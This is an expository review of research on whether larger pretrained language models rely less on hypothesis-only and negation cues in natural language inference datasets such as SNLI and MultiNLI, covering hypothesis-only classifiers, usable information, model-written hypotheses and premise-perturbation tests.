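# Do larger pretrained language models stop relying on hypothesis-only and negation cues?

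## The task, the cues and the models being compared

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment, is the task of judging how two sentences relate. A model receives a premise, which it takes as given, and a hypothesis, which it judges against the premise. It returns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if it must be false, neutral if the premise leaves the answer open. Suppose the premise is "A nurse is pouring coffee in a hospital corridor." Then:

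- "A person is indoors" is an entailment.
- "The nurse is tired after a long night shift" is neutral.
- "Nobody is in the corridor" is a contradiction.

All these labels depend on the premise. If the premise were changed to "The corridor is empty", the hypothesis "Nobody is in the corridor" would become an entailment. Yet someone who saw only that hypothesis could guess "contradiction" and usually be right, at least on the standard datasets, where sentences with "nobody" nearly always have that label. A cue is a feature of the input that predicts the label in a dataset but doesn't determine the correct answer, and a shortcut is a decision rule based on a cue. Shortcuts work on the usual test set because its examples contain the same cues as the training examples, but they fail when the cue points to the wrong label.

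Several papers drew attention to these cues in 2018. Language models have since grown from a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to well over a hundred billion. Researchers disagree about whether the larger models depend less on cues, partly because some experiments that look alike measure different things.

### How the hypotheses came to carry cues

Two large English datasets supply most of the evidence. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI. About 2,500 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote three more: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original captions became premises and the new ones hypotheses, which gave 570,152 pairs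 spread almost evenly over the three labels. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same procedure to create MultiNLI. Its 433,000 pairs were written by 387 people, and its premises come from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. Both datasets are still used to evaluate large models, for example in *Lost in Inference* (2024).

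People who must write three sentences per caption, quickly and many times over, fall into routines. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for the traces of these routines, which they named annotation artifacts. They scored each word *w* against each label *l* by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) · p(l)) ] = log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

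The score is zero when the word carries no information about the label. Since each label covers about a third of the data, a word that occurred only in contradictions would score log 3, the maximum. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts, which keeps very rare words from ranking at the top.

The words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" turned out to be especially common in contradictions, because the quickest way to write a false caption is to deny the true one. Román Jaimes (2025) recounted SNLI's training data in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* and found 1,784 hypotheses with the phrase "nobody is", all of them contradictions. Denying the caption works so well in SNLI because both sentences describe the same scene, and readers treat the caption as a full account of it. If the caption mentions a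 boy in a pool, "Nobody is in a pool" must be false.

Entailed hypotheses tend to be vague or general. Writers called a dog an "animal", a guitar an "instrument" and a beach "outdoors", and they replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses add a detail that the premise neither confirms nor rules out, often an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", or a clause giving a cause or purpose. This detail makes neutral hypotheses longer, so length is also a cue. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60 percent of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

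Some of these cues may come from the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that these examples primed the workers. But the sample false caption put the pets on a couch and contained no negation, so the examples cannot explain the use of "nobody". Workers more likely used it because it made false captions easy to write.

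Cues can also appear in sentence pairs generated from templates rather than written by people. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found strong cues in one such dataset, although the largest relative effects were in SNLI and MultiNLI. Changing the writing task has not proved an easy fix. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tried new collection procedures, and models that saw only the hypothesis did worse on the resulting data, but the paper warns that lower data quality might be the reason.

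### A negation cue is one hypothesis-only cue among many

A hypothesis-only cue is any feature of the hypothesis that predicts the label, such as its length, its style, or a particular word or phrase. One type is the negation cue, a word such as "no", "not", "never" or "nobody" in the hypothesis that is associated with the contradiction label. Discussions of the subject often conflate negation cues with hypothesis-only cues in general.

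Many strong cues don't involve negation, so a model could ignore negation entirely and still guess many labels from the hypothesis. Román Jaimes found that 86 percent of SNLI hypotheses containing "is sleeping" are contradictions, as are 85 percent of those containing "a cat". Sleeping is incompatible with almost any activity in a caption, and Gururangan and colleagues attribute the cat cue to the many photographs of dogs. Individual cue words also appear in only a small share of contradictions. Among the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in each dataset, the most common appears in 3.2 percent of contradictions in SNLI and 7.6 percent in MultiNLI.

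Negation also differs between the two datasets. Williams and colleagues counted it in 5 percent of SNLI's development examples (those set aside for checking models while they are being built) and 31 percent of MultiNLI's. Of the MultiNLI examples with negation, 48 percent were contradictions, compared with roughly a third of the whole dataset. Negation is therefore a common but fairly weak cue in MultiNLI, while SNLI has phrases that are rare but nearly decisive. A result about negation on one dataset may not carry over to the other.

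Negation is still the obvious cue to study. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the top features that a hypothesis-only model learned for contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never", with an average confidence of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for the top neutral features and 0.58 for the top entailment features. But a model that stops relying on "not" may still use every other cue in the hypothesis, and an experiment on negation alone would miss this. Word overlap is a separate kind of cue because computing it requires both the premise and the hypothesis. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) accordingly lists "overlap bias" separately from "lexical bias".

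### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

In pretraining, a model learns to predict words in a large body of ordinary text, without labels from human annotators. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They picked 15 percent of the word pieces, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. BERT is an encoder, a model in which every position can use the whole text. A decoder, such as a GPT model, uses only the preceding text and learns to predict the next word, which is why it can generate text.

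Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. For NLI, BERT takes the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, and a new output layer turns the model's summary of that sequence into three scores, one per label. In BERT-base the summary is a list of 768 numbers, so the new layer has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights. Fine-tuning also adjusts all 110 million pretrained parameters. The labelled examples usually come from SNLI or MultiNLI, so this is the stage when a model can learn those datasets' cues.

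In prompting, the user states the task in words and the decoder continues the text, with no change to its parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, distinguishes few-shot prompting, which typically includes 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt, from zero-shot prompting, which gives only an instruction. Because a zero-shot model has no task-specific training set from which to learn cues, Brown and colleagues expect it to avoid them unless they occur very broadly in the pretraining text. Pretraining on web pages can also take in benchmark examples by accident, so a zero-shot model may still have seen the data.

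### Why "larger" is seldom the only difference

The models in this literature differ in size by more than four orders of magnitude. *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the miniature BERTs at the small end. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) retrained BERT with a better procedure, and *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ettin, a set of matched encoders and decoders. The figure for GPT-3's training text comes from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

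| Model | Type | Parameters | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | encoder | 4.4 million | books and Wikipedia |
| BERT-mini | encoder | 11.3 million | books and Wikipedia |
| BERT-small | encoder | 29.1 million | books and Wikipedia |
| BERT-medium | encoder | 41.7 million | books and Wikipedia |
| BERT-base | encoder | 110 million | 3.3 billion words (16 GB) |
| BERT-large | encoder | 340 million | 3.3 billion words (16 GB) |
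| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 355 million | 160 GB |
| Ettin | encoders and decoders | 17 million to 1 billion | up to 2 trillion tokens |
| GPT-3 family | decoders | 125 million to 175 billion | 300 billion tokens (largest model) |

Attributing a change in behaviour to parameter count alone is risky, because the models also differ in how they were trained. RoBERTa-large has the same architecture as BERT-large, and its slightly higher parameter count comes from a bigger vocabulary. Tripling the parameters from BERT-base to BERT-large raised accuracy on MultiNLI's test set from 84.6 to 86.7 percent. With size nearly constant, Liu and colleagues raised accuracy on the development set from 86.6 percent with BERT-large to 90.2 percent with RoBERTa-large. Better training on the original books and Wikipedia accounted for 2.4 points of that gain, and training longer on ten times as much text accounted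 for the rest. An experiment that compares BERT-base with RoBERTa-large therefore changes the model's size, training method, amount of training text and length of training all at once.

Comparisons between encoders and decoders have been even less controlled, and Weller and colleagues designed Ettin to address this. They trained both types on the same data with nearly the same recipe, so that at each size a pair differs only in its attention pattern and prediction task. The encoders' MultiNLI accuracy rises from 79.5 percent at 17 million parameters to 89.2 percent at 150 million and 91.8 percent at 1 billion. The 150-million-parameter encoder also beats the older BERT-large, which is more than twice its size. These scores don't show whether the larger encoders rely less on cues, because using cues also improves accuracy on an ordinary test set.

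Encoders of this size are still widely used. Weller and colleagues counted 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025, and *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) builds new classifiers on Ettin models from 17 million parameters up. Researchers tend to fine-tune encoders but prompt the largest decoders. Comparing BERT-tiny with GPT-3 therefore mixes the effect of size with those of data, architecture and, above all, exposure to the cue.

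Theoretical arguments differ on whether larger models should rely more or less on these cues. Brown and colleagues argue that models have more potential to exploit spurious correlations when they are more expressive and their training data is narrower, which would make large fine-tuned models the most vulnerable. Du and colleagues argue that small models are more prone to capture spurious patterns because they have less capacity, citing comparisons in which the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa generalise better than the base versions. Both arguments could hold if a larger model is better able to exploit a cue but can also do more of the task without it.

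### Three questions about a cue

Whether a dataset contains a cue does not depend on the size of the model, and counting can establish it. Poliak and colleagues divide the number of hypotheses that contain a given word and have a given label by the total number that contain the word. If this proportion is much higher for one label than for the others, the word is a "give-away".

The standard test of whether a model can use such cues is a hypothesis-only classifier, which is trained and tested with the premises removed. If it beats always guessing the most common label, the dataset contains some cue and this model can use it. Failure is harder to interpret. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, reports results for two 27-billion-parameter decoders with and without the premise. Without it, their F1 scores (a measure combining precision and recall) fell from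 77–88 to 21–29, below the 33.3 of random guessing, and the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But these decoders had not been trained on the dataset's labels, so they had no chance to learn which words go with which label there. They may also have answered "neutral" whenever the premise was missing. A classifier trained on the hypotheses would be a stricter test.

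For a full-input model, one trained or prompted with premise and hypothesis together, the question that matters is whether it still uses the cue, and a hypothesis-only score cannot answer it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) explain why with a thought experiment in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A person trained on examples without the premises has to rely on artifacts, but the same person given the complete examples may learn to do the task properly. Hypothesis-only results are therefore "agnostic warning signs" that a full-input model might be ignoring the premise. From experiments with RoBERTa-base on two datasets, Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that NLI models don't ignore context. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that full-input models may still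 rely on the hypothesis, depending on the task and the data.

Each kind of study can answer only some of these questions. Word counts describe the dataset but not how models behave. A successful hypothesis-only classifier shows that a cue exists and that one model can use it. To test whether a full-input model relies on the cue, researchers need examples in which the premise and the cue point to different labels. Even then, the model may answer wrongly for another reason, such as processing "not" incorrectly.

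## Classifiers that see only the hypothesis

### The first scores

In 2018 two groups independently trained classifiers on hypotheses alone and found that they could correctly label more than half of the standard test examples. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. It correctly labeled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test examples. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9 percent on the "matched" test set, which comes from the same genres as the training data, and 52.3 percent on the "mismatched" set, which comes from other genres. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3 percent on SNLI and about 35 percent on both MultiNLI sets. Two other simple classifiers gave similar results, so the finding was not specific to fastText. Many later studies use the examples that fastText got wrong,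 which are called the "hard subset" of each dataset.

Poliak and colleagues took InferSent, a neural NLI model from before BERT, and removed the half that processes the premise. The remaining recurrent network processes the hypothesis in both directions, encodes it as one vector and predicts the label from that vector. They trained it separately on ten datasets. The accuracies below are on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where they are on the matched development set.

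| Dataset | Where the hypotheses come from | Pairs | Most common label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | crowd workers | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI | crowd workers | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | templates about the roles of people and things in an event | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | automatic paraphrases | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| JOCI | text-generation systems | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
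| SciTail | school science questions turned into statements | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| SICK | existing sentences edited by rule | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | photo captions, simplified | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | premises with one adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | premises with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The classifier beat the majority baseline on six datasets and gave every example the most common label on the other four. On SPR it also beat the best published result for a model that used the premises, which was 80.6 percent.

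Poliak and colleagues saw no clear link between these results and the way each dataset was made. Dataset size fits the results better, since the four datasets on which the classifier failed are also the four smallest. Those four may still contain cues that the classifier had too few examples to learn.

### Scores for pretrained classifiers

Researchers have since trained pretrained models on hypotheses alone, often as a side check in a paper about something else. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, trained a BERT classifier on SNLI's hypotheses. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced a dataset of examples written to fool models, includes a RoBERTa classifier trained on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI together. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, used RoBERTa-large. Proebsting and Poliak (2024),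 in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, compared BERT-base with Naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from each word separately. They trained both on the hypotheses written for about a third of SNLI's premises, and trained BERT-base for only one epoch.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* reports the largest comparison, covering twelve fine-tuned text models, including base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5. T5-1.1-large had the best hypothesis-only score on MultiNLI.

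| Classifier | Parameters | SNLI (%) | MultiNLI, matched / mismatched (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | none | 34.3 | 35.4 / 35.2 | Gururangan and colleagues |
| Naive Bayes | not pretrained | 64 | not reported | Proebsting and Poliak |
| fastText | not pretrained | 67.0 | 53.9 / 52.3 | Gururangan and colleagues |
| Recurrent network | not pretrained, apart from its word vectors | 69.0 | 55.5 / 55.2 | Poliak and colleagues |
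| BERT-tiny to BERT-medium | 4.4 to 41.7 million | no figure | no figure | |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 72 | not reported | Proebsting and Poliak |
| BERT | size not stated | 70.1 | not reported | Feng and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | size not stated | 71.8 | 62.0 / 62.0 | *Adversarial NLI* |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 71.9 | left out (see below) | Kavumba and colleagues |
| T5-1.1-large | about 0.8 billion | not reported | 61.7 | *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness* |
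| Decoders above 1 billion | | no figure | no figure | |

The omitted figure is 90.1 percent, which Kavumba and colleagues report for RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI's hypotheses alone. It is 28 points above the other RoBERTa result and almost equal to RoBERTa-large's score when it also sees the premises. The most likely explanation is that the classifier was given the premises by mistake. Kavumba and colleagues also used this classifier to divide MultiNLI into examples with and without cues, which makes that division doubtful too.

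Pretraining adds a few points on SNLI and six or seven on MultiNLI, but there is little sign that scores rise with model size. RoBERTa-large does no better than BERT-base on SNLI, despite having three times as many parameters and far more training data. On MultiNLI, the twelve models in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness* all scored between 20 and 30 points above the majority baseline. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the studies differ in training data and test split. None of these studies trained a miniature BERT, or any model with more than a billion parameters, on the hypotheses of SNLI or MultiNLI.

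### The ceiling on hypothesis-only accuracy

One reason to expect the scores to level off is that no classifier can pass a certain limit, however large it is. A hypothesis-only classifier must give the same answer every time it sees the same hypothesis *h*. The best it can do is to choose the label *y* that most often goes with *h*. Its accuracy on that hypothesis is then the largest of the three probabilities p(y | h), and the highest possible accuracy on the whole dataset is the average of this quantity over all hypotheses:

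ceiling = Σ_h p(h) · max_y p(y | h)

Consider an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs with only three different hypotheses, each of which appears with many premises.

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody is outside" | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| "Someone is outside" | 300 | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| "Someone is waiting for a friend" | 40 | 320 | 40 | 400 |

Always answering "neutral", the most common label, gives 37 percent accuracy. A very small classifier might learn only that "nobody" goes with contradiction and answer "neutral" to everything else. It would get 90 + 370 = 460 pairs right, or 46 percent. A larger one that can tell all three hypotheses apart would get 90 + 300 + 320 = 710 right, or 71 percent, which is the most that a classifier of any size could get from the hypothesis alone.

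Suppose two full-input models are trained on the same data. Model A uses every premise correctly and gets all 1,000 pairs right. Model B does the same except that it answers "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears, so it misses the ten entailed pairs in the first row and scores 99 percent. The best hypothesis-only accuracy is 71 percent in both cases, because it depends on the dataset and not on either model. Replacing the 46-percent classifier with the 71-percent one also gives us no information about A or B. The two models would differ only on pairs such as "The street and the gardens are empty" followed by "Nobody is outside", which B gets wrong.

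The example also shows that a single cue may contribute little. If the 100 "nobody" pairs had been half contradictions and half entailments, the word would no longer help distinguish those labels, but the ceiling would fall by only four points, to 67 percent. A high hypothesis-only score is therefore weak evidence about negation in particular.

Nobody knows the ceiling for SNLI. The probabilities p(y | h) describe how often each label would come up if workers kept writing the same hypothesis for new captions. Most real hypotheses occur only once or a few times, so we can't estimate these probabilities by counting labels. Each classifier's accuracy on unseen examples gives an estimated lower bound on the ceiling. Scores that stop at about 72 percent may mean that the ceiling is near, or that these classifiers share a weakness.

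In DPR, the smallest dataset Poliak and colleagues tested, one premise is "People raise dogs because they are obedient". The hypothesis replaces "they" with a noun, correctly in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient" and wrongly if the noun is "people". Anyone who knows a little about dogs can label such a hypothesis without the premise, since it contains nearly all the same information. Poliak and colleagues remarked that this design should suit a hypothesis-only classifier very well, but theirs scored 50 percent, no better than guessing. A larger pretrained model would probably do better, and part of the gain would come from knowledge about dogs and people rather than from annotation artifacts. So even when a larger model scores higher because of its size, it may not be better at exploiting cues.

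### Usable information

Accuracy counts only whether the top answer is right. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, propose a finer measure that also takes account of confidence, and that makes explicit whose ability it describes. Their starting point is that encrypting a text leaves all of its information about the label in place, in Shannon's sense, while making most of that information useless to an ordinary classifier. The measure therefore refers to a family of models V, such as all the versions of BERT-base that fine-tuning could produce:

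H_V(Y) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[ −log₂ f[∅](Y) ]

H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[ −log₂ f[X](Y) ]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that model f assigns to the correct label given the text X, and ∅ is an empty text. The first line is the uncertainty of the best model in the family given the empty text. The second is the uncertainty given X, and the usable information is the first minus the second, in bits. To estimate it, one fine-tunes the same pretrained model twice, once with the texts and once with blanks, and compares the results on held-out examples. With three equally common labels, a text can supply at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

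For BERT-base on SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues found the following averages for the examples of each label:

| BERT-base reads | Entailment (bits) | Neutral (bits) | Contradiction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| premise and hypothesis | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| the same words in random order | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The hypothesis alone gives BERT-base a little under half of the information it gets from the full pair. The premise alone gives it no useful information, as expected when each caption appears with all three labels. The hypothesis-only values are also strikingly similar for all three labels. If negation supplied most of the information, the value for contradictions should be much higher than the others, but the cues for neutral and entailed examples supply almost as much.

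The two rows come from separately trained models, so we can't conclude from them that a full-input BERT takes half of its answer from the hypothesis. The full-input model might get the same half by comparing the two sentences, without ever using the shortcut that the hypothesis-only model had to rely on.

In this framework, greater size cannot hurt in principle if the larger family of models, V, contains every model in the smaller family, U. The best member of V then leaves no more uncertainty about the labels than the best member of U does. This guarantee does not apply to RoBERTa-large and BERT-base, because they have different vocabularies and pretraining, so the first does not contain the second. The guarantee also covers only the best member of a family, which training on a limited number of examples may not find. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' own runs on SNLI, the models became less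 confident in correct answers well before they began to give wrong ones. Usable information peaked within the first few passes over the data and was at its lowest by the tenth, when accuracy had dropped only slightly.

### Testing the full-input model itself

A hypothesis-only score comes from a separate model, so it does not directly show whether a full-input model uses the premise. To test this, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness* replaces the premise with another real one rather than deleting it. If a model's answers stay the same after deletion, it may have been ignoring the premise, or it may be reacting to an input unlike anything in its training, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Using replacement, the study found that models trained on some question-answering datasets used the whole input, even though classifiers that saw only the question did very well on those datasets.

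*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It makes a narrower change, altering one cue in a record and leaving the error as it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

### When a low score misleads

Feng and colleagues built two datasets to show that a low hypothesis-only score doesn't mean a dataset is free of shortcuts. For the first, they copied every SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the label's name. Every hypothesis now occurs equally often with each label, so a hypothesis-only classifier can't exceed one-third accuracy, but a full-input model can score 100 percent by reading the label in the premise. A premise-only classifier would reveal this shortcut, so the second dataset hides the label in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis.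 The label can always be identified from the two words together, but not from either one alone.

Real data contain milder versions of the same thing. Feng and colleagues gave their BERT classifier each SNLI hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 percent, so the extra word corrected 15 percent of the hypothesis-only version's errors. In one corrected example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". No person would call that a contradiction, but children who look at a camera in SNLI's captions are usually smiling, and the most similar training examples were contradictions about crying children whose premises also ended in "camera". This kind of cue depends on both sentences, so a hypothesis-only test would not detect it even if a model relied on it heavily.

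A low score may also reflect what the classifier was trained on. *Adversarial NLI* was collected in three rounds, in which annotators kept writing hypotheses until they found one that the current model got wrong. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI scores 33.1, 29.4 and 32.2 percent on the three test sets, where guessing gives 33. Adding the training hypotheses from Adversarial NLI and a fact-checking dataset raises the scores to 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8 percent on the same test sets. The test hypotheses therefore did contain cues, but different ones from those in SNLI and MultiNLI. *Adversarial NLI* suggests that some bias always remains in how people phrase hypotheses, such as more negation in contradictions.

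In the second and third rounds, RoBERTa scored only 48.9 and 44.4 percent with access to the premises, hardly more than without them. The examples were chosen because models of this type got them wrong, so the full-input model may have used the premises and still answered incorrectly. The small difference therefore doesn't show that it ignored them.

Hypothesis-only models also score low on some other datasets. On *ConjNLI* (2020), a set of examples that depend on words such as "and" and "or", a hypothesis-only RoBERTa reaches 35.15 percent. On RTE and WANLI, two further NLI datasets, the best hypothesis-only models in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness* beat the majority baseline by 10.5 and 7.4 points, against 26 on MultiNLI. These differences between datasets are large compared with any effect of model size on SNLI or MultiNLI.

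### Hypotheses written by language models

The clearest evidence that the score depends on the data comes from an experiment that kept the classifier fixed and changed who wrote the hypotheses. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, an extended version of their 2024 paper, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave language models nearly the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers. GPT-4, Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version) and Mistral 7B each wrote three hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training captions, which produced 133,629 training pairs per model. Proebsting and Poliak excluded a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77 percent of its labels in a sample of 300 pairs.

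They then trained the same two hypothesis-only classifiers on each dataset and tested them on hypotheses from the same writer.

| Writer of the hypotheses | Labels judged correct (%) | Naive Bayes (%) | BERT-base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 92.7 | 64 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7 | 80 | 86 |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 92 | 96 |

BERT-base scores 24 points higher in the bottom row than in the top row, with the same number of parameters. On SNLI, fastText and RoBERTa-large differ by only five points.

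Like the crowd workers, the models wrote hypotheses in repetitive patterns, but the models' patterns were narrower. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Mistral described people on benches about as often. Using only ten well-chosen words, Naive Bayes passed 60 percent accuracy on each of the model-written datasets, but it barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. Some of the words that revealed the label came from the examples in the instructions. "Someone" and "catch", for instance, were both in the sample neutral caption and became signs of neutral hypotheses in Llama 2's data.

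The importance of negation varies by dataset. In Mistral's data, "not" occurs in 8,068 hypotheses, 94 percent of them contradictions. Negation matters little in GPT-4's data, which has the strongest hypothesis-only cues. Its ten most frequent giveaway words for contradiction include "swimming", "pool", "alone" and "library", but no negation words.

GPT-4's hypotheses also share some of the same patterns as those written by people. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scores 88 percent on GPT-4's, compared with 72 percent on SNLI itself. Proebsting and Poliak checked whether the models had copied SNLI from memory and found little overlap in wording between the model-written and human-written hypotheses for the same caption. GPT-4 seems to have used the same strategies as the human writers but more consistently, with vague words for entailments and an added purpose or feeling for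 neutral hypotheses.

The three models in the table differ in size, maker and training, so their results cannot establish that more capable models leave stronger cues. The share of correct labels also rises from Mistral to GPT-4, and wrong labels lower the score that any classifier can reach, so some of the increase in scores may come from cleaner labels. Still, researchers who train larger models on unfiltered, machine-written NLI data may be exposing them to stronger cues than the ones that first prompted this research.

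### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Researchers seldom fine-tune the largest decoders, so the nearest counterpart to these experiments for such models is a multiple-choice test with the questions removed. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four models, ranging from Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) to Llama 2 70B. They showed each model only the answer options, after a few solved examples in the same format. The questions came from ARC (school science), MMLU (academic subjects at many levels) and HellaSwag (choosing how a short description continues).

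Accuracy was above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, with the largest gain, 33 points, for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag. Accuracy also rose with size across the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. No other comparison in this group of studies shows partial-input accuracy growing steadily within one family of large models. Balepur and colleagues suggest that larger models may exploit artifacts more.

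Their other results complicate that reading. They fine-tuned T5-large to answer from the options alone, and on HellaSwag it reached 72.1 percent, better than Llama 2 70B's 58.5. People wrote the right answers in HellaSwag and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style can reveal the right answer. On ARC, T5-large stayed close to the majority baseline while the prompted models beat it. Balepur and colleagues infer that on ARC the prompted models used knowledge from pretraining rather than statistical patterns in the dataset. However, ARC's training set has only about a thousand questions, so T5-large may have failed because it had too few examples, which may also be why Poliak and colleagues' classifier failed.

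Memorised answers did not seem to explain the success either. When the prompts kept the question but made the options blank or identical, a model could answer only by remembering the right letter, and accuracy rose slightly above the baseline just once. Another possible explanation was that the models inferred the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B to write a question that fit the options and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC cases in which the invented question was answerable and led to the right option. In 42 percent of these cases, the invented question meant the same as the original.

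Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models that can reason in writing before answering. All scored well above chance when given only the answer choices, and GPT-5 got 55.7 percent on ARC this way. Reasoning improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of 36 model-dataset combinations, and longer reasoning added little.

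The models' written reasoning gave some idea of how they chose, and some of it was shallow. One model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Another, given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, chose the engine as the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. That was correct, but the model answered wrongly when the authors replaced the engine with a gas stove. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. When the reasoning on ARC included a guessed question, the guess matched the original in 83 percent of cases where the model picked the right option and 9 percent where it picked a wrong one. Cases without a guessed question aren't counted, so 83 percent is not the share of all correct answers reached this way. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer. It passed three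 standard checks, but the authors treat it only as "soft evidence".

This probably doesn't carry over very far to NLI datasets like SNLI. In a multiple-choice test, four options on the same topic narrow down what the question could be, and the question determines the answer. But a single hypothesis such as "A person is outdoors" is compatible with many premises. Guessing the topic of the photo doesn't help much, because the crowd workers wrote an entailment, a neutral sentence and a contradiction for every caption. To guess a premise that gives the right label, a model would already need some idea of the label.

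There are some exceptions. In DPR, the hypothesis nearly contains the premise. SciTail's hypotheses are statements like "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a model with enough scientific knowledge can judge true or false without the premise. If true statements are more often entailments in SciTail, that knowledge would raise the score. Even on SNLI, a capable model might infer that a caption containing "sleeping" is probably false because photographers seldom take pictures of people asleep. That would be more sophisticated than counting words, but it still wouldn't use the premise.

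## Changing the premise to see whether the model notices

Hypothesis-only scores do not show whether a full-input model uses the premise. To test this, researchers change the premise, keep the hypothesis the same and compare the model's answers before and after.

### Why deleting the premise is a poor test

The simplest change is deletion, but it gives a fine-tuned model an input unlike anything in its training.

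Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) develop this objection in detail in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Earlier critics had argued that accuracy could drop after deletion either because information was lost or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues think this argument is too weak when the subject is one particular trained model, since the deletion plainly caused the change. They object instead that the model's new answer reveals little about what it learned from the data. For example, suppose BERT learns to label single words as positive or negative, and an experimenter then replaces a word with BERT's mask symbol. That symbol never occurred in the sentiment data, so BERT's response to it depends on the model's starting state and on accidents such as the random seed.

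An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) removed unimportant words from SNLI hypotheses for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The remaining words were mostly nonsense to human readers, yet the model's confidence fell only slightly. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes averaging a model's predictions over possible replacements for a word instead of erasing it.

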